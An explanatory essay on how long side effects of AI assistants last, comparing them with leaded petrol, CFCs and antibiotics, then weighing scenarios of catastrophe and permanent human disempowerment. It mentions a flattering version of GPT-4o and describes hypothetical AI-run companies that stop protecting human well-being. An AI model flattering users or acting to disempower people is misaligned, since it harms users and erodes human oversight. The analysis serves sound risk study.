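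Students may be more vulnerable than doctors because they have not yet learned the skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did much better on the practice problems, but when they took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. The exams came straight after the practice sessions, so the study did not test whether the pupils caught up later.

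### How fast skills return

Nobody has measured how quickly people regain a skill they lost through using AI, but the Norwegian trial gives a rough upper limit for experienced doctors. Their examinations after the tool was removed took place on average about four months later than their examinations with it. If the doctors had lost any skill by the time the tool was removed, they had probably regained most of it within those months.

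Older research suggests that cognitive skills can fade a great deal after a year without practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) combined 53 studies and found that after more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training. But most of those studies tested people on tasks they had only recently learned. A doctor with 27 years' experience, the average in the Polish study, probably forgets more slowly.

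Relearning is also usually faster than learning. In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus showed that he could relearn a forgotten list of nonsense syllables in less time than he had first taken to memorise it. Professionals who have lost a skill can therefore expect to recover it fairly quickly, as long as they get the chance to practise. Pupils who never learned algebra and new doctors who have only ever worked with AI would need ordinary teaching, because they have nothing to relearn.

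### How long persuasion lasts

Opinions that people form in conversation with a chatbot fade, but more slowly than one might expect. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues in which a chatbot praised social media, 60% of the initial shift in opinion remained after three weeks. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained among participants questioned again a month after a political conversation with a model.

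These results can be compared by converting them to half-lives. If opinion drifts back by a constant proportion each day, and a share *f* of the shift remains after *t* days, the half-life is

*t* × ln 2 / ln(1/*f*)

The estimated half-life is about 29 days in the experiment by Velez and colleagues and 20 to 24 days in the one by Hackenburg and colleagues. With a half-life of four weeks, about 90% of a shift would be gone three months after the last conversation.

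Fading also limits how much persuasion can build up. If an assistant nudged a user's opinion by the same small amount every day and nothing faded, the total after a year would be 365 nudges. With a half-life of four weeks, about 2.4% of the existing shift fades each day, so the total levels off at about 41 nudges. This estimate is rough, because two measurements can't show that the rate of fading is constant, and the shift may fade quickly at first and then stop fading.

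Some changes of mind don't seem to fade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a model that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. The effect may have lasted because the model gave specific evidence against each person's own reasons. However, the model was arguing for the truth, and it is not clear that belief in false claims would last as well, since people can come across evidence against them.

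A temporary opinion can have lasting results if someone acts on it. If a voter changes their mind in October, votes in November and changes it back in December, the vote still counts. The X users who followed new accounts did something similar on a smaller scale, and posts from those accounts then gave them more reasons to keep their opinions.

### Words that language models made popular

Language models use some words unusually often, and researchers have used these words to trace the models' influence. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined more than 15 million abstracts of biomedical papers. In 2024, the word "delves" appeared more than twenty times as often as expected from earlier trends. This shows mainly that scientists were using models to write, and by itself it is little evidence about the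 scientists' own vocabulary.

Speech is better evidence of a change in people. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues analysed recordings of academic talks and podcasts and found that speakers used words such as "delve" and "meticulous" noticeably more often after ChatGPT's release. Some academics may have read from scripts that a model helped write, but this is less likely in a conversational podcast.

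At least some of these changes reverse. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became less common in the abstracts of scientific papers soon after people publicly identified it as a sign of ChatGPT in early 2024. Less conspicuous words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant", kept becoming more common. Researchers apparently removed the words that readers might recognise as ChatGPT's, though newer models may also have used "delve" less.

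None of these studies shows what would happen if people stopped using language models, because the models remained available throughout. A word can also stay in use without the models once people have learned it from each other. Using "meticulous" more often is harmless. The case of "delve" suggests that people can quickly correct a widespread change once they notice it, even while its cause is still present.

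### Which effects lasted

The durations in the table are how long researchers followed each effect, so many of the effects could have lasted longer.

| What researchers or companies measured | How long it lasted | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Political views of X users after they switched the algorithm off | No reversal within seven weeks | Moderate. The experiment was large and randomised, but users had chosen their original feeds |
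| Which accounts X users followed after they switched the algorithm off | No significant change within seven weeks | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Use of GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 190 days after OpenAI first removed it | Strong for the dates. The figure for remaining use is the company's own |
| Protest over GPT-4o's retirement | Declining but still present after six weeks | Weak as a guide to ordinary users, because the protesters selected themselves |
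| Deaths that plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT | Permanent | Allegations that no court has tested |
| Doctors' detection of adenomas on days without AI | Lower for three months, while they still used AI on other days | Weak to moderate. Patients and workloads also changed |
| Doctors' detection of polyps after losing AI | No significant loss about four months later | Moderate against a large loss, weak against a small one |
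| Pupils' exam results after practising with a chatbot | Lower immediately, with no later test | Strong for the immediate effect, none for persistence |
| Political opinions after one conversation with a chatbot | 36% to 42% of the shift remained after a month | Strong |
| Weaker belief in a conspiracy theory | No fading within two months | Strong |
| Use of words that ChatGPT favours | "Delve" declined within months, while other words kept spreading | Weak on persistence, because the models remained in use |

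## Earlier technologies whose side effects outlasted their use

AI assistants have been in wide use for only about four years, so nobody can yet measure their long-term effects. Older technologies have longer records. Leaded petrol, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases once common in fridges and spray cans) and antibiotics caused harm while working as intended, unlike the complex plants whose accidents Perrow studied. The harm persisted after people stopped using these products or tried to use them less.

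| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people chose it for | Smoother, more powerful engines | Cooling without fire or poison | Curing infections |
| What that goal left out | Lead in the exhaust | Gas that escapes | Bacteria that survive |
| First credible warning | 1925 | 1974 | 1940 |
| End of main uses | 1996 on US roads, 2021 worldwide | 1996 in richer countries, 2010 in the rest | Still in use |
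| Years from warning to worldwide end | 96 | 36 | None yet |
| What remains | Lead in soil and bones, lost IQ points | An ozone layer that is still recovering | Resistant bacteria |

A warning counts as credible here if an expert gave a specific reason for it.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921, the General Motors engineer Thomas Midgley found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, a kind of uneven burning that wastes power and damages engines. Filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923. The next year, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant that made the additive.

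At a government conference in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would poison the public so gradually that it would be in nearly universal use before anyone noticed. His warning anticipated Collingridge's dilemma by 55 years. A committee then examined 252 men over a few months, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research. Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry funded, did most of that research for about four decades.

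Kehoe found lead even in Mexican farmers who lived far from traffic, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. The farmers had probably absorbed it from the glaze on their dishes. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that the typical American carried about 100 times the natural amount. Earlier researchers had been comparing people with a lot of lead in their bodies to people with slightly less.

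The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, though small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel.

In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points per person. Much of the lead came from petrol, and the total is approximate because the researchers had to infer early exposure from petrol consumption. No parent could notice a loss of 2.6 points in one child, but if everyone lost that much, the share of people with an IQ below 70 would rise from about 2.3% to 3.4%.

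Lead from petrol persists in the environment because it is an element and does not break down. It binds to soil, and wind and traffic stir it up again. *Strong evidence for the continued contribution of lead deposited during the 20th century to the atmospheric environment in London of today* (Resongles et al., 2021) attributes up to 40% of the lead in the city's airborne particles to petrol burned decades earlier. Lead also stays in people's bones for decades.

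Removing lead from a child's blood doesn't undo the damage to the brain. Rogan and colleagues (2001) tested this in *The Effect of Chelation Therapy with Succimer on Neuropsychological Development in Children Exposed to Lead*, a randomised trial with 780 children. The drug lowered blood lead, but three years later the treated children did no better on cognitive tests than those who had taken a placebo.

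The ban still protected later children quickly, though it did little for those whom lead had already harmed. The average blood lead level of US children aged one to five fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to less than 1 by the 2010s.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also helped to develop CFCs, in 1928. Many fridges then used poisonous gases such as sulphur dioxide, and leaks could kill people. CFCs don't burn, and they aren't poisonous at ordinary concentrations, because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light.

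Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this warning in 1974. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which became known as the ozone hole. A NASA satellite had also recorded the loss, but the program that processed the data had flagged the readings as probable errors.

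Human activity was damaging the ozone layer before Molina and Rowland's paper warned about it. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* reports model simulations in which the decline in upper-stratospheric ozone between 1950 and 1964 was about 11 times as large as natural variability. Better instruments could therefore have detected the decline about a decade before the warning, but nobody was measuring that layer worldwide.

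Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, in 1987. According to the 2022 UN assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level under current policies by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (World Meteorological Organization, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). That assessment is the latest full report, and NOAA's page on the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) schedules the next for the end of 2026.

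The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the CFCs that damaged it stay in the air for decades. A molecule of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, survives for about 100 years on average, so around 61% of any release is still in the air after 50 years. Old fridges and insulating foam also still leak CFCs. According to the World Meteorological Organization, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared.

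The ozone layer can recover because sunlight constantly makes new ozone from oxygen, so people only had to stop adding chlorine and wait. Recovery cannot undo the deaths from skin cancers that the extra ultraviolet light caused in the meantime.

The treaty also left a gap by exempting ozone-depleting substances that factories use to make other chemicals. Negotiators made this exemption because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. They estimate that about 3.6% escapes and that such use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, this could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. That implies an original date of 2066, well after the assessment's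 2040 for most of the world. The two sources probably define recovery differently, so the length of the delay is more useful than the date.

Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments agreed to reduce HFC use. The 2022 assessment estimated that this agreement would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

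### Antibiotic resistance

In 1940, before doctors had begun using penicillin widely, Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain described a bacterial enzyme that destroys it. Alexander Fleming, who had discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that exposing bacteria to doses too small to kill them would make them resistant. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones with less competition. A doctor who prescribes one is trying to cure the current patient, but much of the harm from resistance falls on later patients.

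The GRAM Project, an international research group, estimated in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024) that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021. These people would probably have survived if their infections had responded to drugs. Another 3.57 million people died with resistant infections that might have killed them anyway. Both figures rely heavily on modelling because many countries keep poor records.

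Antibiotic resistance sometimes persists after doctors stop using a drug, even though it often slows a bacterium's growth, which suggests that it should disappear. British doctors cut their prescriptions of sulphonamides, an older family of antibiotics, by 97% during the 1990s. *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK despite national prescribing restriction* (Enne et al., 2001) reports resistance in 46% of samples at a London hospital in 1999, compared with 40% in 1991.

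Antibiotic resistance can persist after a drug falls out of use for two main biological reasons. Bacteria can acquire further mutations that remove the reproductive disadvantage of resistance, and genes for resistance to several drugs often sit on the same piece of DNA, so using one drug preserves resistance to the others.

In 1995, Denmark banned avoparcin, an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster. *Effect of abolishment of the use of antimicrobial agents for growth promotion on occurrence of antimicrobial resistance in fecal enterococci from food animals in Denmark* (Aarestrup et al., 2001) reports that resistance to avoparcin in one species of gut bacteria fell from 73% to 6% in chickens by 2000. In pigs, it stayed at about 20% until farmers also cut back on tylosin, a different drug whose resistance gene was linked to the one for avoparcin, and then fell to 6%.

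Resistance is therefore partly reversible, but reversing it may require changing something other than what originally caused it. Banning antibiotics entirely would cause far more deaths than it prevented. Even narrow limits took decades to introduce. A British committee recommended restricting the use of antibiotics to promote growth in animals in 1969, and the EU banned the last of these growth promoters in 2006.

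### What made CFCs easier to fix

Four conditions made CFCs easier to phase out. Few companies produced them, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Substitutes were available or could be developed. Scientists could measure the gases in the air, and a treaty set the same deadlines for every large producer.

Very few companies made the lead additive for petrol, and engineers had known since the 1920s that alcohol also prevented engine knock. That was not enough to prevent leaded petrol's widespread use, because lead's harm was hard to see, partly because almost everybody had some in their blood. CFCs were easier to trace because they have no significant natural source, so any CFC in the air came from a factory. In 2018, scientists found from monitoring data that somebody was making CFC-11 again despite the ban. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions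 soon fell.

The Antarctic ozone hole's size varies from year to year even as the ozone layer recovers. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (Axios, 2025). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, which NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, attributes to unusual weather. Someone who compared only those two years would think the treaty was failing. Measurements of the ozone-depleting chemicals show the trend much more clearly.

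AI assistants meet the first condition fairly well, because two companies receive most US prompts to the leading assistants. Models with published weights are an exception. They somewhat resemble the CFCs in old fridges, although the files, unlike fridges, don't wear out.

Whether a workable substitute exists depends on the side effect. OpenAI had a less flattering version of GPT-4o that it could restore within days. Schools could replace chatbots that give answers with ones that give hints, but pupils who want finished answers may not choose a tutor that withholds them. DuPont could also give up CFCs fairly cheaply because they brought in only about 2% of its sales, whereas OpenAI's assistant is its main product.

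AI seems to compare worst with these earlier technologies in how easily its side effects can be measured. People flattered each other and forgot skills long before chatbots, and a bad decision leaves no chemical trace to show whether AI caused it. As with lead, the comparison group is also shrinking, because more and more people use generative AI. Governments could test people's skills now, while many still work without it, to give later researchers a baseline, but they would have to keep paying for the tests. The WMO warns that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), and the treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that governments failed to agree on new monitoring stations in November 2026.

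Places such as the EU, California and New York have AI laws, but there is no AI treaty like the Montreal Protocol, which every country has ratified. The Protocol also pays poorer countries to comply, through a fund of $695 million for 2027 to 2029. Governments might reach a similar agreement on AI if they could point to a harm as obvious as the ozone hole.

AI can be withdrawn faster than earlier technologies, since a company can shut off a hosted model in a day. Whether the damage lasts after that depends on whether the damaged thing repairs itself, as the ozone layer does. Some opinions that chatbots have changed gradually revert on their own, but pupils who never learned a skill still have to learn it.

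### The harms that never came

The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 and 2013, cover many cases, from asbestos to mercury, and find a common pattern of early warnings and late action. The agency selected these cases because things went wrong, and it describes most of them as "false negatives", in which warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Such a selection can make technology look more dangerous than it is.

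If people had adopted a thousand major technologies, a book about twenty disasters would look the same whether twenty or two hundred of those technologies had caused lasting harm. We can learn from such a book how people ignore warnings, but we can't use it to estimate how often a side effect runs the full course, which is the probability *p* on which the six-step argument depends.

Problems that were solved without much notice are especially easy to leave out of a history like this one. In the 1950s, detergents that bacteria couldn't digest covered rivers with foam. Manufacturers developed degradable ones, and the US industry had switched by 1965. This case fits the lesson from CFCs, because the foam was obvious, a substitute existed and there were few manufacturers. It also counts against the view that side effects usually persist.

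To address the problem, the agency looked for false alarms for the 2001 volume but found none strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. One candidate was the millennium bug, a flaw in how computers stored dates. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. It is unclear whether the danger was small or the repairs worked, because nobody tested what would have happened without them.

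In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four involved unnecessary regulation. One was the 1976 US swine flu campaign, which vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccinations probably caused several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disorder.

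Critics had picked those 88 cases themselves, so finding only four false alarms among them is fairly good evidence that regulators seldom act on a harm that turns out to be imaginary. The other 84 harms were not necessarily real, because some were still uncertain and in other cases nobody had regulated anything. Cambridge Network published a critique objecting that, under the definition used, an alarm could count as false only if somebody had taken preventive action. The definition therefore excludes feared harms that everyone ignored and that never occurred, which are the cases a sceptic would want counted.

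The review therefore responds to the claim that precaution is usually wasted, but mostly does not address the selection problem. A fair test would list technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out, then track all of them. Even this test would miss harms that nobody had linked to their cause, such as the effect of CFCs on ozone, which was unrecognised in 1964.

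## Catastrophe: whether accumulated side effects could become permanent

The last of the six steps is that a few side effects could be catastrophic. No measured side effect of AI, such as lower exam marks or shifted political opinions, is close to catastrophic. The case for catastrophe therefore depends on effects that haven't happened yet, and consists mostly of reasoning about how they might.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

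Researchers have not agreed how large a disaster must be to count as a global catastrophe. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a 2008 book on the subject, thought ten million deaths or $10 trillion of damage would clearly be enough. Grey and Segerie use a threshold of a tenth of the world's population affected. The 1918 influenza meets both thresholds, since it killed 50 to 100 million people and infected several times as many.

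An existential catastrophe is one that humanity never recovers from. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Bostrom's definition, which covers the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord defines it more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) lists Ord's examples, which include an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a dictatorship that nobody can end.

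Suppose a pandemic killed four billion people, but the survivors' descendants rebuilt everything within three centuries. Now suppose instead that nobody died early, but people permanently lost all say over their future. Only the second is an existential catastrophe under these definitions. Bostrom and Ord give permanence this much weight because a permanent loss affects everyone who would have lived later. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably think the pandemic worse.

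### Harm that nobody intends

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that a technology can lead to disaster by changing people's circumstances so that sensible people make dangerous choices. They argue that the usual search for someone who intended the disaster or a machine that failed is therefore often too narrow. On one account of the First World War, Europe's trains worked as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered.

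In a smaller but better documented case, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Early commentary had wrongly blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

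This structural argument assumes that a technology changes incentives for many people and that no single person or company can reduce the risk much by behaving better. Both assumptions are fairly easy to accept. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't claim that the resulting harm would be permanent, and they cite the Montreal Protocol as a case in which governments changed the incentives together.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, go further. They classify large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable, and one of their six types covers harms for which nobody is. Their main example is a fictional "production web":

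1. Companies adopt AI because it helps them and their customers.
2. Competition pushes them to automate more of their work, and to trade mainly with other automated companies because those respond faster.
3. People fail to agree on when to slow down or stop.
4. The automated companies come to supply each other with everything they need. They no longer depend on human workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

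In the story, life improves for years. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they rely on these companies for food and power and can't stop them, while farmland, drinking water and even oxygen dwindle. The best ending is a shutdown followed by decades of hardship.

The fourth step has the least evidence. No group of companies is close to running mines, ports and chip factories without people, and even automated companies would have owners and operate under laws. Critch and Russell offer the story as an illustration and don't estimate its probability. Their real-world example of unaccountable harm is the 2010 flash crash, which people reversed within the hour.

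In another of Critch and Russell's stories, which is closer to the agreeable assistant, a chatbot often advises people to get some distance from whatever is stressing them. Users like it in a six-month test, but the test doesn't include whole groups of friends. Once more than half of people in their twenties use the chatbot, friends find that they have all had the same advice, and many leave their jobs or colleges together. This seems much more plausible than the production web, but it is also much easier to repair, since people can go back to college. Critch and Russell suggest that an AI system should take account of how many copies of it are running. Advising one person to have lunch in Central Park is harmless, but a million copies giving that advice on the same day would fill the park.

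### Many small harms and one large shock

Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligent system causes it abruptly. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms interact and weaken society's ability to recover, until society collapses after a shock it could once have survived.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a society can repair 10 units of damage a year, and each unrepaired unit reduces that capacity by 0.1 because broken things get in the way of fixing others. A shock of 30 units cuts the capacity to 7. If ordinary life causes 4 units of new damage a year, the backlog shrinks by 3 in the first year and eventually disappears. With 8 units of new damage a year, the backlog grows by 1 in the first year and faster after that.

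| New damage each year | Shocks the society can recover from |
|---|---|
| 4 | Below 60 |
| 8 | Below 20 |
| 9 | Below 10 |
| 9.5 | Below 5 |

A society with 9.5 units of new damage a year repairs all of it on time and looks healthy, but has lost most of its safety margin. Someone who counted only unrepaired damage would see no difference between the four rows until the shock.

Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040, after years of AI-made disinformation, mass surveillance, job losses and insecure household devices. AI-driven cyberattacks then black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information enough to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The cyberattacks that trigger this are deliberate, as are some of the earlier harms, so side effects are only part of the cause.

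Bales divides a similar argument into three claims: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that together they will do much more damage than they would separately, and that the total damage will be existential. The first is close to certain. Power grids and financial crises provide some evidence for the second, though there is none yet from AI. Bales aims only to show that the third is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately leaves out ways AI might help.

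Kasirzadeh's argument is weakest in the step from collapse to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is good evidence that shocks spread, but it doesn't show that the damage is permanent, since world output was back above its 2019 level by 2021. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and says that researchers still need to build and validate models of these feedbacks.

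### If institutions stop needing people

Another argument doesn't depend on a shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts by observing that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. One reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these institutions can't run without them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

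If AI did most of this work, the less obvious reason would disappear and the other would weaken, since a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers' labour. Competition would push companies and governments to hand this work to AI even if no AI system sought power and all did what their operators asked. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but decide less and less, and absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

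The obvious remedies may move the problem from the economy or culture into politics. If people lost their wages, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens who once funded the state would then depend on it, and the state would need their consent less. Asking the state to protect culture from AI-made propaganda would also give it more power over what people hear.

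Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the loss might last. Throughout history, soldiers and police could refuse orders, and a population could revolt as a last resort. Machines might not refuse, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began.

Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and so need less from their citizens, provide some evidence. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people keep a great deal of political influence in rich democracies, although few of them work. These cases suggest that established institutions can protect people whose labour nobody needs, but people still run all of those institutions.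 Kulveit and colleagues point out that nobody has ever seen an institution that didn't need people, which makes their central premise hard to confirm or refute.

The least supported claim in "Gradual Disempowerment" is that disempowerment would be global and permanent. This would be true only if people lost power in every major country and no later generation could regain it. "Gradual Disempowerment" gives no estimate of how likely this is, and maintains that people can still prevent it. Data on individual chats, such as those Sharma and colleagues collected from Claude's users, can't settle the question, because a person can let an assistant make a decision without making the state any less dependent on its citizens.

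Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In their accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas real people organise, strike and vote for restrictions. Jedlička expects major social conflict over AI, perhaps before the technology is advanced enough to cause the feared outcome, and thinks this conflict could make a trend branch or reverse.

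This criticism of the emphasis is fair but slightly overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, and argue that it would lose its force. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, citizens' resistance to surveillance leads to more surveillance. Resistance can also preserve people's dependence on AI. The largest user protest over an AI model so far, the #keep4o campaign, demanded that OpenAI keep a model it wanted to withdraw. Jedlička lists attachment among the social forces that could redirect AI's course, but attachment could lead to more dependence as well as less.

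### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both changed society enormously. They argue in part that a new capability takes a long time to change the economy. As they explain in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. In slides for a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says transformative effects take decades.

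The other part is resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Restricting who can have advanced AI relies on a single chokepoint, which may fail. Resilience spreads the defences across society, so that no single failure is decisive. In the repair example, where new damage adds 8 units a year, raising the society's repair capacity from 10 to 15 units a year would let it recover from shocks of up to 70 units instead of 20. The extra capacity would work whatever caused the damage, and nobody would need to predict the shock.

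Narayanan and Kapoor developed their argument about resilience mainly for misuse. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says they should have been clearer that resilience also matters for more diffuse risks. They have also become more demanding about institutions. The slides say "we're on track" in preparing for catastrophic risks, but *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published on 10 November, describes institutions as an important source of stability that needs serious reform, and resilience as the most neglected defence.

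A critic on an online forum replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual early effects don't show that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. Narayanan (2026) partly agrees, arguing in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the comparison with earlier technologies holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves rapidly.

But Kulveit and colleagues also expect gradual change, which makes the loss hard to notice. The two sides therefore disagree more about what people will do with the extra time than about the speed of adoption.

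### What a claim of permanence has to show

People have recovered from enormous shocks. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, and the population took roughly two centuries to return to its earlier size. Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that a typical Japanese city bombed in the Second World War regained its relative size within 15 years. Even Hiroshima was back on its earlier growth path by about 1975.

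In all of these recoveries, survivors knew how to do the necessary work, buildings elsewhere were still standing, and the economy needed the survivors' labour. The recoveries are therefore strong evidence that destruction alone is not permanent, but weaker evidence about a slow loss of skills or influence. The record is also biased, because a species that had failed to recover would not be around to study it.

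In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) ask anyone who claims a route to existential catastrophe to name the endpoint and explain why neither safeguards nor later restoration efforts would prevent it. They don't argue that the risk is low.

| Endpoint | What people permanently lose | What would not be enough to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Every living person | A disaster that kills billions |
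| Irreversible collapse of civilisation | The capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation | A collapse that lasts for centuries |
| Permanent disempowerment | Influence over civilisation's course, and any realistic way to regain it | Heavy reliance on AI for decisions |

They separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of escaping permanent loss once it has happened:

*P*(existential) = *P*(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(existential without *C*)

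*C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if it occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a catastrophe this century is 10%. The first term is then 0.1% if *Q* is 99% and 5% if *Q* is 50%. Two people who agree on the chance of catastrophe could therefore differ by a factor of 50 on the first term because one is more confident that people would rebuild. The second term covers gradual disempowerment, which may happen without a catastrophe.

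Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against concluding that damage is permanent because recovery is delayed. A society that hasn't recovered after 50 years may still recover later. A claim of permanence needs to identify a mechanism that keeps blocking recovery, such as the echo in Qiu and colleagues' lock-in model, which grows faster than new evidence can correct it.

By this standard, none of the four arguments is complete. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't claim an endpoint. Critch and Russell describe extinction, but in a story. Kasirzadeh describes an irreversible collapse without showing what would prevent rebuilding. Kulveit and colleagues come closest, because they name disempowerment as the endpoint and explain why voting, strikes and revolt might all stop working.

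The standard could delay action too long, because nobody can observe permanence in advance and a government might wait for a full account of it. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for an argument rather than proof, which seems reasonable. An incomplete argument can still justify precautions with few drawbacks, especially ones that keep choices open while people learn more.

### Small risks, repeated

In a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, Nassim Taleb and four co-authors used the idea of ruin from gambling to argue that even small chances of permanent loss should be taken seriously. A gambler who loses everything can't win it back, so a good average return doesn't protect against ruin. If the chance of ruin is *p* every year, the chance that it happens within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% a year, this is about 63% over a century. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of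 *n* side effects runs its full course.

| Chance of ruin each year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If people keep taking a constant risk, however small, the harm eventually becomes almost certain. Taleb and colleagues concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails for such risks and that whoever wants to take them should bear the burden of proof.

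The usual objection to the argument from ruin is the one Sunstein raised against universal precaution, that it would forbid everything, including doing nothing. If a society without advanced AI faced a 0.3% yearly chance of ruin from pandemics and wars, and AI reduced the total to 0.1%, refusing AI would raise the century's risk from 9.5% to about 26%. The argument would then favour AI. Applying it therefore requires estimating the risks on both sides, which the argument had seemed to make unnecessary.

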